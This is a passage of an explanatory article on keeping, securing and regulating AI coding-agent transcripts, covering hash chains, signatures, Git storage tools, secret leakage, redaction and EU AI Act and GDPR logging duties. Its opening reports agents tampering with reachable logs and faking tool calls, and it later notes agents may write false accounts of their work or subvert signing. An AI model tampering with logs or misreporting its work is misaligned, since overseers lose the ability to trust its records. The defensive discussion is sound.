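OpenAI writes in its own technical report, however, that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two reports may be describing different records, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether its graders and monitors use the same transcripts that METR examined. METR's finding therefore doesn't disprove OpenAI's statement, although a forum post, *The agents used better integrity primitives*, treats the finding as proof that it is false.

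*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents changed some logs they could reach, but those logs weren't the source of the transcripts, and the investigators saw no successful change to the source itself. The faked calls were already false when the system recorded them, so protecting a stored log from later edits would not have exposed them.

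### Protecting the log

An ordinary transcript has little protection of either kind. Claude Code saves it as plain text in the developer's home folder, and an agent that runs commands with the developer's permissions may be able to change it. Suppose one of Ana's tests had failed and somebody edited record 5 from "5 passed, 1 failed" to "6 passed". The file would still be valid JSONL, and the parent links would still work because they depend on the records' identifiers, not their contents, so neither Ana nor an auditor could detect the edit from the file alone.

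There are three common defences, and an organisation can combine them.

With separate write-only storage, the harness sends each new record to another machine immediately. The harness's account on that machine can add records but can't read, change or delete them, so an agent that later takes over Ana's computer can't alter records that have already arrived. The copy also survives a reset of the agent's container. The storage machine's administrators can still change the records, and an agent in control of the harness can stop sending them or send false ones.

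**Hash chains.** In practice, any change to a piece of data gives it a different hash. In a hash chain, each record's code also depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ),

where H is the hash function, rₙ is the n-th record and hₙ is its code. If someone changes record 5, then h₅ no longer matches, and correcting it changes h₆, h₇ and h₈ as well. Git links its commits in a similar way. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute all the codes, so Ana must keep a copy of h₈ somewhere else. With that copy, an auditor can show that the first eight records are the same, and in the same order, as when she saved it. Without it, someone could even cut off records 7 and 8, and the remaining chain would look perfectly valid.

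To create a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to compute it from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text. An agent that can use the key can sign any text, so the signing program has to run where the agent can't control it or use its key.

| Protection | What it can show | What it leaves open |
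|---|---|---|
| Separate write-only storage | The agent's machine didn't change the record after it arrived | Whether the harness sent everything, and whether administrators changed it |
| Hash chain, with the latest code kept elsewhere | Nobody changed, removed or reordered records up to that point | Who wrote them, and whether they were true |
| Signature | The key holder signed this exact record | Whether other records existed, and whether this one was true |

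*The agents used better integrity primitives* recommends that the program that runs the tools sign each tool call, outside the agent's control. It also recommends timestamping records and linking them in a hash chain with "forward security", which means that someone who steals the current key can't use it to forge earlier records. The paper distinguishes an audit trail, which records "what happened, verified", from an ordinary log, which only shows what probably happened.

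A transcript can be labeled "verified" and still be false or incomplete. An agent that can interfere with the program that runs its commands can make it sign a false result, and the signature will still pass every check. Even a program that works correctly may record only part of the work. Numbering the records shows when one has gone missing, because it leaves a gap in the sequence, but it can't reveal an action that was never recorded.

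To find missing or false records, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log. If endpoint software on Ana's computer listed a database command that appears in none of the session's files, the transcript would be incomplete even if its signature were valid. If she ran the six tests on a clean copy of the final commit and one failed, she would have good reason to doubt the signed "6 passed", or to look for a difference between the two machines.

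## Should transcripts be kept in the project's Git history?

Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, already links its commits in a hash chain and copies them to every developer's machine. Some developers want to keep transcripts in Git too, next to the code produced in those sessions. Two companies, Entire and SpecStory, sell tools for this and have published much of the argument for it.

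A commit is a saved version of a project's files, together with an author, a date, a message and the identifier of the previous commit. Git calculates the commit's own identifier from all of these, so changing any of them changes the identifier. If Ana corrects a typo in a commit message, Git creates a new commit to replace the old one. Teams also routinely replace commits by rebasing, which re-creates a series of commits on top of a newer version of the project, and by squashing, which combines several commits into one, usually when a team merges finished work. Anything Ana attached to the old commits may not carry over to the new ones.

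### Four ways to attach a transcript

| | Ordinary file | Git note | Separate branch or store | Link in the commit message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (copying the repository) | Everyone gets the transcript | Git leaves it out unless configured | Git copies a branch but leaves out other kinds of storage | Everyone gets the link only |
| Squashing | The file stays | The note usually stays on the old commit | The connection survives if the new message keeps the identifier | The link survives if the new message keeps it |
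| Rebasing | The file stays | The note stays on the old commit unless configured | The identifier moves with the message | The link moves with the message |
| Deletion | Earlier commits still contain it | The notes' own history still contains it | Depends on the storage | Depends on the company that holds the log |
| Change of host | Moves with the code | Needs a separate push | Needs a separate push | Still points to the old host |

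SpecStory stores transcripts as ordinary files in the project. When Ana starts Claude Code with `specstory run`, SpecStory saves each conversation as Markdown in a `.specstory/history` folder. She can then commit, branch and merge the conversations like code, as SpecStory's *Never lose another Claude Code session* advertises. This is the sturdiest method because the transcript is part of the project itself, but it is also the most intrusive. Every clone includes every conversation, and a search for `parse_date` returns old discussions of the function along with its code.

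A Git note is text that Git attaches to a commit without changing the commit. *git-memento*, a free tool, wraps the usual commit command, converts the current session to Markdown and stores it as a note. Each note is tied to one commit identifier, so a rebased commit loses its note unless the user has told Git to copy it. A walk-through by NEE includes a git-memento command that turns on copying for rebased and amended commits. Those settings apply on the user's machine, so they don't help when a colleague squashes the commits on the Git host's website. Git also keeps a history of the notes, so anyone with a copy of that history can still read a deleted note.

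Since March 2026, GitHub's cloud agent has linked each commit to its session log through a line in the commit message called `Agent-Logs-Url`, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). GitHub calls this "a permanent link", but the log stays on GitHub's servers, where anyone with access to the repository can read it. Users can archive these cloud sessions but not delete them, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. If the project moves to another host, its commits will still link to GitHub, and developers without access there won't be able to read the transcripts.

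Some tools combine methods. Traces stores a short note that links to a session on its own site. Git AI, which records which lines an AI wrote, uses notes for the authorship data and has kept transcripts outside Git since version 1.0.0. The project's stated reasons are repository size, access control and the risk of leaking secrets.

Even small notes can cause problems in a very busy project, because they normally share one ref (a name that points to data in Git) that everyone who adds a note has to update. Git AI's *Subagent transcripts and support for earth's biggest monorepos* (2026) reports that in repositories receiving about 1,000 commits an hour, some users' notes never reached the server. Git AI now offers a separate database for such projects.

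### One Entire checkpoint, from capture to retrieval

Entire stores transcripts in the same repository as the code but off the code's branches. It calls each saved record a checkpoint and links it to a commit, unlike Claude Code's checkpoints, which are linked to the user's prompts. Before version 0.10.0, Entire by default put all checkpoints on one branch, `entire/checkpoints/v1`. In repositories set up since then, it gives each checkpoint its own ref, according to Entire's *Checkpoint storage*. In a July post on Entire's blog, Marvin (2026) explained that separate refs stay fast as the history grows and let several agents save their work without competing for one branch.

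In the date-parsing session, a checkpoint would go through these steps:

1. Ana turns Entire on in her repository. It installs hooks that record the session while she and the agent work.
2. The agent repairs `dates.py`, and Ana commits the file. Entire saves the session as a checkpoint and adds its identifier to the end of the commit message, in a line called a trailer.
3. Ana pushes her code to the host, and Entire pushes the checkpoint. If the checkpoint fails to arrive, she sees a warning, but the code still goes through.
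4. Six months later, a colleague wonders why the parser reads the day first. The `git blame` command, which lists the last commit to change each line, leads him to Ana's commit.
5. He passes that commit to `entire checkpoint explain`. Entire reads the trailer, finds the checkpoint and displays it.

The end of the commit message and the matching ref would look like this:

```text
Entire-Checkpoint: 01KVBJCWYA4YW6J5M9GP655HZN

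refs/entire/checkpoints/ZN/01KVBJCWYA4YW6J5M9GP655HZN
```

Entire's *Inspect in the CLI* lists options for viewing a summary alone, the whole transcript, or the original JSONL file. A colleague could also read the checkpoint with plain Git, so the record would still be readable if Entire shut down.

Entire chose trailers over notes because a trailer is part of the commit message, which Git normally copies when someone rebases or amends a commit. However, according to Entire's *Checkpoints*, GitLab drops trailers when it squashes commits unless the team changes its message template. The transcript would still be in the repository, but Ana's colleague would have no identifier to look it up with.

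How a team deletes a checkpoint depends on how it is stored. If each checkpoint has its own ref, the team can remove one by deleting its ref, although copies may remain on the host or in other clones. If the checkpoints are on the older shared branch, the team has to rewrite the branch's history. A team can also keep its checkpoints in a second repository with tighter access, but Entire lists only GitHub as a supported host for that repository.

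Outside contributors usually work in their own fork of the project. Entire doesn't let them push to the team's separate checkpoint repository and sends their checkpoints to the fork instead. Maintainers have the most reason to check how code was written when it comes from a stranger, but the record may be in a repository that the stranger can delete.

### Who publishes transcripts

Anyone who can read a public repository can also read the checkpoints its developers have pushed there. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such checkpoints were used to build the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to compare agents' reports with their actions. A program searches GitHub for public repositories with Entire enabled and downloads their checkpoints. By September 2026 it had gathered almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories.

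Hundreds of projects store transcripts with their code, but they are not representative of software development as a whole. Every developer in the collection installed a new tool, turned it on and pushed their sessions to a public repository. The collection therefore leaves out company code and developers who found their sessions too private to share. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

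The way Entire captures sessions adds another bias. If a developer gives up and commits nothing, Entire normally saves no checkpoint, so the session never reaches SWE-chat. A model rated the success of the captured sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 58.6 if these missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero. A team that relies on commits to preserve its transcripts would also lose some of the failed attempts that people most want to learn from.

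Sessions and commits also don't match one to one, because a session may lead to several commits and several sessions may contribute to one commit. Baumann and colleagues could unambiguously assign committed lines to a single session in only 47.7% of sessions. For the rest, a reader who starts from a commit may need to open more than one transcript or search a long one for the relevant part.

Papers that cite about 5,850 sessions from 205 repositories are using the first release, from April 2026. Between the releases, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%, and the share of agents' code that developers committed rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Other papers filter the collection. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) narrows it to 716 Claude Code sessions in which the agent wrote all the committed code, then selects 100 by drawing from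 each repository in turn. A random draw would have taken about 30 from a single codebase.

SWE-chat records which sessions developers saved but not whether they reopened them. The best-documented readers of these sessions are researchers, who have used them to build benchmarks and to test programs that monitor agents.

### The case for keeping them

A commit shows what changed. Colleagues who want to know why are usually advised to ask the person responsible for the code, who may only have approved an agent's work. *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history* compares the end of each session to the departure of a co-worker who had the full context. It quotes Thomas Dohmke, the former head of GitHub who now runs Entire, as ranking session logs second only to code among a project's products. Its author is building Polygraph, a product that captures sessions, at the software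 company Nx.

Transcripts contain material that commits lack. In SWE-chat, about 40% of the code that agents wrote never reached a commit, mostly because the developer left it out. Some of this code was surely clutter, but it also includes approaches that somebody tried and rejected. In Claude Code, developers corrected, rejected or reported a fault in the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts. A model labeled these responses, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value, but even half that rate would mean that the transcripts hold many human corrections.

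A transcript can also preserve constraints the agent found while working. Suppose Ana's agent had first tried a library that guesses date formats and found that it read 03/04/2026 differently on two machines. The final code would not show this, and the next developer might well try the library again.

Attribution is simpler to record. When Ana commits, Entire can calculate

agent share = agent's lines in the commit ÷ all lines in the commit × 100.

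*AI Sessions* argues that projects need attribution records to comply with software licences. A commit's attribution score is the percentage of its lines that the agent wrote. A one-line fix written by an agent would score 100%, or 50% if the developer had added one comment line by hand. The score describes the commit at the time and doesn't follow the lines afterwards. Entire deliberately doesn't promise lasting attribution for individual lines, because later edits move, split and merge them.

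Later agents may be more likely than people to read old transcripts. Amp's *Read Threads* describes how the coding agent Amp can fetch an old conversation and have a second model extract the relevant part. Ana could ask for the date format discussed in last month's session and get a paragraph instead of the entire file.

Scarlett makes a broader argument for keeping transcripts with the code in *Your Agent Sessions Belong in Your Codebase*, based on the history of science. The Royal Society's motto was "take nobody's word for it", and publishing methods let others check scholars' results. Scarlett works for Entire, but in January 2026, before she joined, she had her agent save every transcript beside the digital art it made so that she and the agent could reuse what had worked. The comparison with science is a weaker argument than reuse, because readers can check a theorem from its published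 proof but need the code and tests to check a program.

In a customer story, SpecStory describes a team that lost its code and couldn't restore it from GitHub. An AI model rebuilt the repository from the team's saved conversations. This is a good reason to keep transcripts, but they would have been lost too if the only copy had been in that repository.

### The case against

Transcripts are large. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) reports that the first SWE-chat release takes up 10.4 GB for 5,850 sessions, an average of about 1.8 MB each. The largest is 61.8 MB. A thousand average sessions would add about 1.8 GB to the Git history before compression, and heavy users reach a thousand quickly. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) draws on more than 29,000 sessions from one developer's agents between February and October 2026.

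People run out of time to read transcripts before they run out of disk space to store them. One of SpecStory's customers saved 238 conversations totalling 2.3 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 153 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Much of a typical transcript repeats files and command output, which a reader can often find elsewhere. When researchers at Yale and Amazon removed the tool results from a set of coding transcripts, the text shrank about fifteenfold.

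There is little evidence that people go back to old transcripts. Some developers who tried saving them report that they never looked at them again, and no study appears to have measured how often people reread them. Agents do use notes written for later work. Gao and Chen found that plans, logs and other working notes made up 25.1% of agents' interactions with documentation in 557 SWE-chat sessions. But the figure counts writing as well as reading, and such notes are far shorter than transcripts.

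Many critics would therefore keep the reasons for a change and drop the conversation. Ana may spend ten messages moving a button around a page, while a later reader needs only its final position and the reason for it. A good commit message or design note gives both and is written for others to read. *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history* replies that separate notes go out of date when nobody maintains them. This is a weakness of design documents, which readers expect to describe the project as it is now. Commit messages avoid the problem because each one explains a single change and stays attached to it.

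A summary has another limit that better upkeep can't remove, because its writer has to guess what later readers will want to know. If Ana's message omits the library that guessed date formats, readers can't recover that detail from the message, whereas they can search a full transcript for answers to questions nobody thought of at the time. An agent may also write a tidy but false account of its own work. Both problems justify keeping the transcript for a while, but neither requires putting it in Git.

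Git is a poor place for anything a team may later need to remove, such as a password or a customer's data. Scarlett also found that many developers who wanted to save their sessions didn't want them stored with the code, some because they had been harsh with the agent or were embarrassed by their mistakes. One of her colleagues expects the discomfort to pass. Until it does, if a team automatically publishes sessions with every commit, people may write their prompts for an audience or turn the recording off.

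#### Mounting old sessions instead

Monperrus proposes leaving the transcripts where the harnesses put them. His "trajectory memory" program makes a project's past sessions appear as a read-only folder inside the project. The folder includes only sessions that ran in that project, with one file per session. The program converts a file to a common format, the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, only when something opens it.

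An agent can search such a folder with the tools it already uses for code. Ana could ask why `parse_date` reads the day first, and the agent would search the old sessions for the function's name. A common word can match most of the sessions, though. In one of Monperrus's projects, "pytest" appeared in 26 of 30.

The method avoids the problems with squashing and rebasing because it doesn't attach anything to commits. But Ana's colleagues can't see her sessions, and Claude Code's 30-day clean-up will empty the folder unless she changes the setting. She should also tell Git to ignore the folder, because otherwise a careless commit could add all the transcripts.

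### Does access to old transcripts help?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether transcripts help human reviewers and maintainers. The nearest evidence concerns the descriptions that accompany proposed changes. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) suggests that clearly organised descriptions may help reviewers understand agents' work faster, but cautions that the clearer descriptions may have come with easier changes or better code.

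*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent more directly, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 99 bug-fixing tasks. For almost every task, a pool of 300 earlier sessions contained one that the benchmark's makers had marked as related. Without any of this history, the agent solved 23 to 26 tasks in each of three rounds, an average of 24.9%.

Giving the agent the right transcript in full didn't help. The agent solved between 22 and 24 tasks in every condition that supplied a transcript or an ordinary summary at the start. The full transcript also raised average usage from the equivalent of 452,000 tokens to 768,000. The agent explored less on its own, taking 50 turns instead of 70, and more often produced a change that couldn't be applied to the code.

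Chen and colleagues had more success with a document of about 270 tokens that listed the earlier fault's location and cause, how the agent fixed it and how it checked the fix. If the new agent failed a test, the program also showed it the old edits once, then removed them from the context. The new agent solved 27.6% of the tasks with this system, at 17% lower cost than without any history. The gain in solved tasks appeared in all three rounds but was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). It may also shrink as models improve, because the same kind of memory helped moderately capable agents but hurt the strongest ones.

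*SWE Context Bench* (2026), the earlier paper that introduced the benchmark, reports better results with summaries. It concludes that old context helps when it is compact and correctly selected, but that letting agents search freely can make them perform worse. Its best summaries raised the share of solved tasks from 26.3% to 34.3%. When Chen and colleagues tried correctly selected summaries with their own agent, it solved 23.2% of tasks both with and without them. Both studies indicate that a pile of old transcripts is not much use by itself.

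Transcripts often helped in the handoff experiments, but the second agent in those experiments was finishing the same job. An agent fixing a different bug months later needs only a small part of the old transcript, and has to work out which part.

Another approach is to turn each session into a lasting instruction. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) had Claude Code review 30 of its own finished sessions and propose changes to the project's instructions and settings. They tested 12 of these changes, one at a time, on later problems from the same projects. In seven of the tests, the agent without the change usually ran into the trouble the change was meant to prevent. The change eliminated the repeated work in two of these seven tests, reduced it in one and made no difference in four.

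One successful instruction gave the command for running the tests in SymPy, a mathematics library. The agent first tried pytest, which wasn't installed, in all five sessions without the instruction and in none with it. But the same file included instructions to run extra checks, and the median session grew from 88 to 156 seconds.

Most of the failures involved lists of tests that were already broken. The agent read the lists but still investigated broken tests that weren't on them. One list included an instruction to treat any unlisted failure as the agent's own fault, which caused extra work in four of five sessions on an unrelated problem. The changes didn't consistently improve the success rate. Treude and Baltes also picked later problems where the lessons could apply, so a random set of tasks would probably have shown less benefit.

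### What to keep from the date-parsing session

The evidence favours putting a short explanation in the commit and keeping the transcript somewhere else for a limited time. For Ana's session, that could mean the following:

| Material | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `dates.py`, and a test that 03/04/2026 means 3 April | Commit | These are the result and a way to check it |
| The reason for the change, and the alternative she rejected | Commit, in the message | A colleague will find it with `git blame` |
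| The main transcript and the subagent's file | Archive for a year, after checking for secrets | Only the subagent's file shows how it searched for callers |
| Encrypted reasoning | Discard after merging | Only the provider can read it, and the job is finished |
| Temporary scripts and separate test logs | Discard | Anyone can run the tests again |

Once Ana has confirmed the subagent's list of callers, her commit message might be:

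```text
Read dates with the day first

Our invoices use 03/04/2026 for 3 April, but parse_date returned
4 March. Both callers, invoice.py and report.py, pass day-first dates.

Rejected: letting callers choose the format. Neither needs it.

Session: 2026-11-30-parse-date
```

The last line is the name of the archived transcript. A plain name is better than a web address because the team can move the archive without breaking the reference. If the archive is gone in two years, readers will still find the answer to their most likely question in the message.

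The database migration needs a fuller record. The agent changed the invoice dates with a shell command, so the project's files don't record the change. Ana should save that command as a script and commit it, and keep the transcript and the database log for as long as anyone might dispute a due date.

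## What can stored transcripts expose, and what does the law require?

A team that archives a transcript also archives everything the agent read during the session. Suppose that Ana's agent has to connect to the invoice database before it can migrate the dates. It opens `.env`, a file in which many projects keep settings and passwords, and the harness saves the result like any other:

```json
{"id":9,"parent":8,"type":"assistant","calls":[{"call":"e","tool":"read","path":".env"}]}
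{"id":10,"parent":9,"type":"results","results":[{"call":"e","output":"DB_HOST=db.internal\nDB_PASSWORD=plum-harbour-42"}]}
```

Claude Code writes anything that passes through a tool to the transcript, according to Anthropic, including file contents, command output and pasted text. Developers normally tell Git to ignore `.env`, but that doesn't protect the second copy in the transcript. From there, the password can spread:

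| Copy | How the password gets there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers | The harness resends record 10 with later requests | The end of the provider's retention period |
| Backup of Ana's home folder | The backup program copies the session files with everything else | Deletion of that backup |
| Export or bug report | Ana sends the conversation to somebody | Deletion by each recipient |
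| Git history | Ana or a tool commits the transcript and pushes it | Rewriting the history, and deleting every clone and fork |
| Summary or handoff note | The model repeats the connection details | Separate deletion of the note |

If the transcript leaks, Ana should change the password before looking for copies. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* (2026) warns that copies of a secret may survive elsewhere even after it is removed from Git's history. Many people never change the password. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites research in which many secrets on GitHub still worked long after developers had committed them.

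Keeping the password out of the session is safer. Anthropic recommends permission rules that stop Claude Code from reading credential files, but a failing program may still print its connection settings in an error message. A stronger method is to keep the password in a vault, a separate program that connects to the database for the agent, so the password never reaches the model or the transcript.

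Full-disk encryption protects transcripts on a stolen laptop. The documentation for OpenClaw, another AI agent, recommends it in *Secrets, storage, and logs*, along with a separate user account if several people share the machine. But neither measure protects against an agent or malicious program that runs under Ana's own account.

### What redaction misses and what it costs

A redaction program replaces secrets in a transcript with placeholders. The simplest kind looks for known patterns, such as the `ghp_` at the start of many GitHub access tokens. Another looks for text that seems random. A string of n characters, each chosen at random from k possibilities, contains

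n·log₂k

bits of randomness. A key made of 40 random letters and digits contains about 238 bits, far more than ordinary words of the same length. But a 40-character Git commit identifier also looks random, and an auditor needs it to find the right version of the code.

Ana's password has no known prefix and consists of ordinary words. A program could recognise it in record 10 from the label `DB_PASSWORD`, but would probably miss it if the agent later wrote "I logged in with plum-harbour-42". *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that existing detectors don't cover credentials in natural-language instructions or in output that goes into the model's context. Screenshots and encoded text cause similar problems.

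Searching for the exact password is more reliable, but the program then needs a list of every secret it should remove, and that list needs protection too. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), a collection of sessions from security agents, therefore keeps the names of private storage areas in a restricted part of the collection, where a redaction program can match them without the public seeing them.

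A program that redacts everything that looks like a secret will also remove a lot of harmless text. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. An automated search found 433 skills that seemed to print a credential, but only 22 printed a secret. The others printed things like a server's address, the name of a credential or an already masked value. If a redaction program had used the same rule, about 95% of its removals would have been unnecessary.

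In Ana's session, a filter for personal data could do more damage than a password filter. Many such filters remove dates because they can be dates of birth. If the filter replaced both 03/04/2026 and 3 April with `[DATE]`, the transcript would no longer show what was wrong with the parser.

Redaction can also break a replay. If the agent changed a password in a settings file, the edit call contains the old text that the replay program must find. If a placeholder replaces the password in that call, the program finds no match in the original file. Ana can avoid this by replacing the password with the same placeholder, such as `[SECRET_1]`, throughout the transcript and in the starting files. This also lets readers see when two commands used the same password. She has to redact before computing any hashes or signatures, because later changes would look like tampering.

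Some publishers remove far more. Richards and colleagues note that TraceLab took out the prompts, tool inputs and agent output before releasing its records. The records are still useful for studying how much work agents do and how long it takes, but an auditor couldn't use them to find out what any one agent did or why.

No redaction program on the user's side can read encrypted items. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal data in 315,320 encrypted reasoning blocks from 6,708 public agent sessions. The providers have since fixed the weakness that exposed this data. Ana should remove all encrypted items before sharing a transcript, even though this makes the copy less useful for resuming the session.

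### How often secrets appear

In the CAI collection of 230,935 sessions, users often pasted credentials into a prompt with a short request such as "here's my env, continue from the failed run", and the agent used them in its next tool call. In 1,758 sessions, or 0.76%, users pasted details of working systems, such as internal server names. One common kind of login token came mostly from recorded web traffic, so a filter for `.env` files alone would have missed most of these tokens.

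Security testers routinely handle other people's systems and credentials, so these numbers may be higher than for ordinary programming. The figures for skills are lower. The 22 confirmed leaks came from a search of tens of thousands of skills, although the search couldn't detect secrets that appear only when a skill runs. An earlier study that ran the code confirmed 352 leaks in 17,022 skills, about 2%.

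Larger surveys cover public files of every kind:

- *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools, and 2,117 of those still worked.
- Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets. His company, Truffle Security, makes software that searches for secrets.

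None of these studies gives the share of ordinary coding transcripts that contain a working password, but they show that published secrets are common and many remain usable. The risk also grows with the retention period, because a developer who follows Willison's advice to keep old transcripts also keeps any passwords in them.

### Customers, clients and colleagues

Ana can change a leaked password, but not a customer's name, address or debts. If her agent prints ten rows of the invoice table to check the dates, the transcript contains personal data about ten customers, most of whom will never know the transcript exists.

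A client's business information may need protection even if it doesn't identify anybody. If Ana works as a contractor, the transcript may contain the client's source code, prices or plans, and her contract may forbid her to share them with other companies. Sending this information to a model provider, or pushing the transcript to a repository that other contractors can read, could then break the contract. The client could also lose trade secret protection, because the EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

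Removing names from account records is only a partial safeguard. When Richards and colleagues collected public sessions from GitHub without asking the developers to opt in, they kept each user's login name, numerical identifier and account creation date but left out names, email addresses and biographies. The collection also includes the developers' prompts, which may contain personal details. The researchers omitted repositories that were no longer available when they gathered the data, but a developer who deletes a repository now can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

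Transcripts also show how a developer works. A manager could see when she started work, how often she corrected the agent, what she didn't understand and whether she swore at it. The manager could compare her with colleagues by the number of prompts or the share of code an agent wrote, although neither measures the quality of her work. If employees expect managers to read their transcripts, they may ask the agent fewer questions or use personal accounts that the company can't protect.

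### The EU AI Act's rules on logs

The EU AI Act requires logging only for high-risk AI systems. It divides the duties between the provider (here, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it at work).

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
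| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Six months is a minimum. The texts in activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both require a retention period that suits the system's purpose, which may be longer. Both also allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to set a different rule. Claude Code's default of 30 days would be too short for transcripts that served as the logs of a high-risk system.

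Under Article 12 of the Act, logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The Act doesn't require a complete transcript, and it prescribes specific contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for certain biometric systems. Vaughan argues that Codex's encrypted instructions to subagents would conflict with a requirement for "full traceability", but Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". Encryption could still make that standard harder to meet if a risk could be identified only by reading the instructions.

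#### Is a coding agent a high-risk system?

An ordinary coding agent is probably not high-risk. The Act puts two kinds of AI in that category. The first is AI intended for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which the National Law Review summarises as including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, when the product needs an outside safety assessment. General software development isn't on the Annex III list, and Ana's date parser isn't a safety component.

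Vaughan considers it "straightforward" to argue that a coding tool is high-risk if a team uses it to build medical device firmware, safety-critical software or financial systems, but this seems too broad. The agent helps write the firmware but isn't part of the device. The firmware may have to meet strict rules whether a person or an agent wrote it. An AI model built into the device to detect dangerous heart rhythms could be high-risk, but that alone wouldn't make the agent that helped program it high-risk.

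*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, narrows the definition of a safety component. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or efficiency don't qualify. The term "Agentic AI" appears in the amendment only in a list of codes for organisations that assess AI systems, which doesn't make agents high-risk.

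Using AI to analyse transcripts could be a high-risk use, because Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or to influence promotion and dismissal. If Ana's employer bought an AI system that read coding sessions and ranked the developers, that system would probably be high-risk. If the employer repurposed an ordinary coding agent for this, it could take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that such tools can also create risks under employment law.

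The European Commission explained how it interprets these categories in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published for comment in May. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, so the employer couldn't avoid the rules by having a manager approve each ranking. Splitting the work between agents might not help either. The law firm Freshfields says a component of an agent system can stay outside the category only if it is separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

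The Act exempts some systems for listed uses from its high-risk category, including those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that converted session files from one format to another might qualify. The Act always treats profiling for a listed use as high-risk, so the exemption would not cover a program that profiled individual developers.

Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives. National law may go further. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say when an employer introduces technical systems that can monitor employees, whether or not the systems use AI.

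#### When the duties apply

The logging duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many commentaries give 2 August 2026, which was correct until the amendment came into force on 27 July. Vaughan opens an article with the old date and gives the postponement further down.

These rules normally apply to a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Coding products change so often that a company may soon lose this exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

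### Access, erasure and portability under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to personal data in transcripts, even when the AI risk is low. It doesn't cover purely personal activities, such as a hobbyist's private project. In a company, most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A model provider that handles the data only on the company's instructions is a processor, which has fewer duties but must help the controller answer people's requests about their data.

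If Mr Weber, one of the ten customers in Ana's transcript, asks her employer for a copy of his data, the company normally has one month to answer. It must search for his data in the invoice database and in any transcripts it still has. He has a right to his own data in an understandable form, but not automatically to the whole transcript, and the company must protect the other nine customers' privacy when it answers.

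If he asks for erasure, the company may have to keep his invoice for tax purposes, but that duty doesn't automatically justify keeping the extra copy in a coding transcript. The company could delete the transcript, or his row in it, and still keep the invoice. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data the company needs to bring or defend a legal claim. But the GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary, so Ana's employer should delete transcripts it no longer needs even if nobody asks.

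Encrypted items make both requests harder to answer. If the hidden reasoning mentions Mr Weber, Ana's employer can't find the mention by searching, because it has the reasoning only as ciphertext. It can delete its own copy of the whole item, but it would need the provider's help to find out what the item contains.

The right to data portability is narrower. It lets a person receive the personal data they provided to a controller in a common, machine-readable format and take it elsewhere, if the controller processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. Someone with a consumer account could probably use it to obtain the personal data in their prompts. European regulators say the right also covers data observed from a person's activity, but not data the controller inferred from it. The right therefore may not cover all of the model's replies, and it is a poor basis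 for demanding the hidden reasoning.

The right also belongs to the person, not the employer, so a company can't use it to move its source code or all of its developers' sessions. A new provider doesn't have to make an old session work either, so Ana might receive a valid JSON file that no other harness can resume.

A company that collects transcripts to repair software can't assume that it may also use them to supervise employees, for example in performance reviews, because the GDPR limits the use of data to purposes compatible with the original one. Employees' consent may not solve the problem, since they may feel unable to refuse. A company that needs some monitoring should define the purpose beforehand, tell employees about it and collect no more than that purpose requires.

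### Session data under the Data Act

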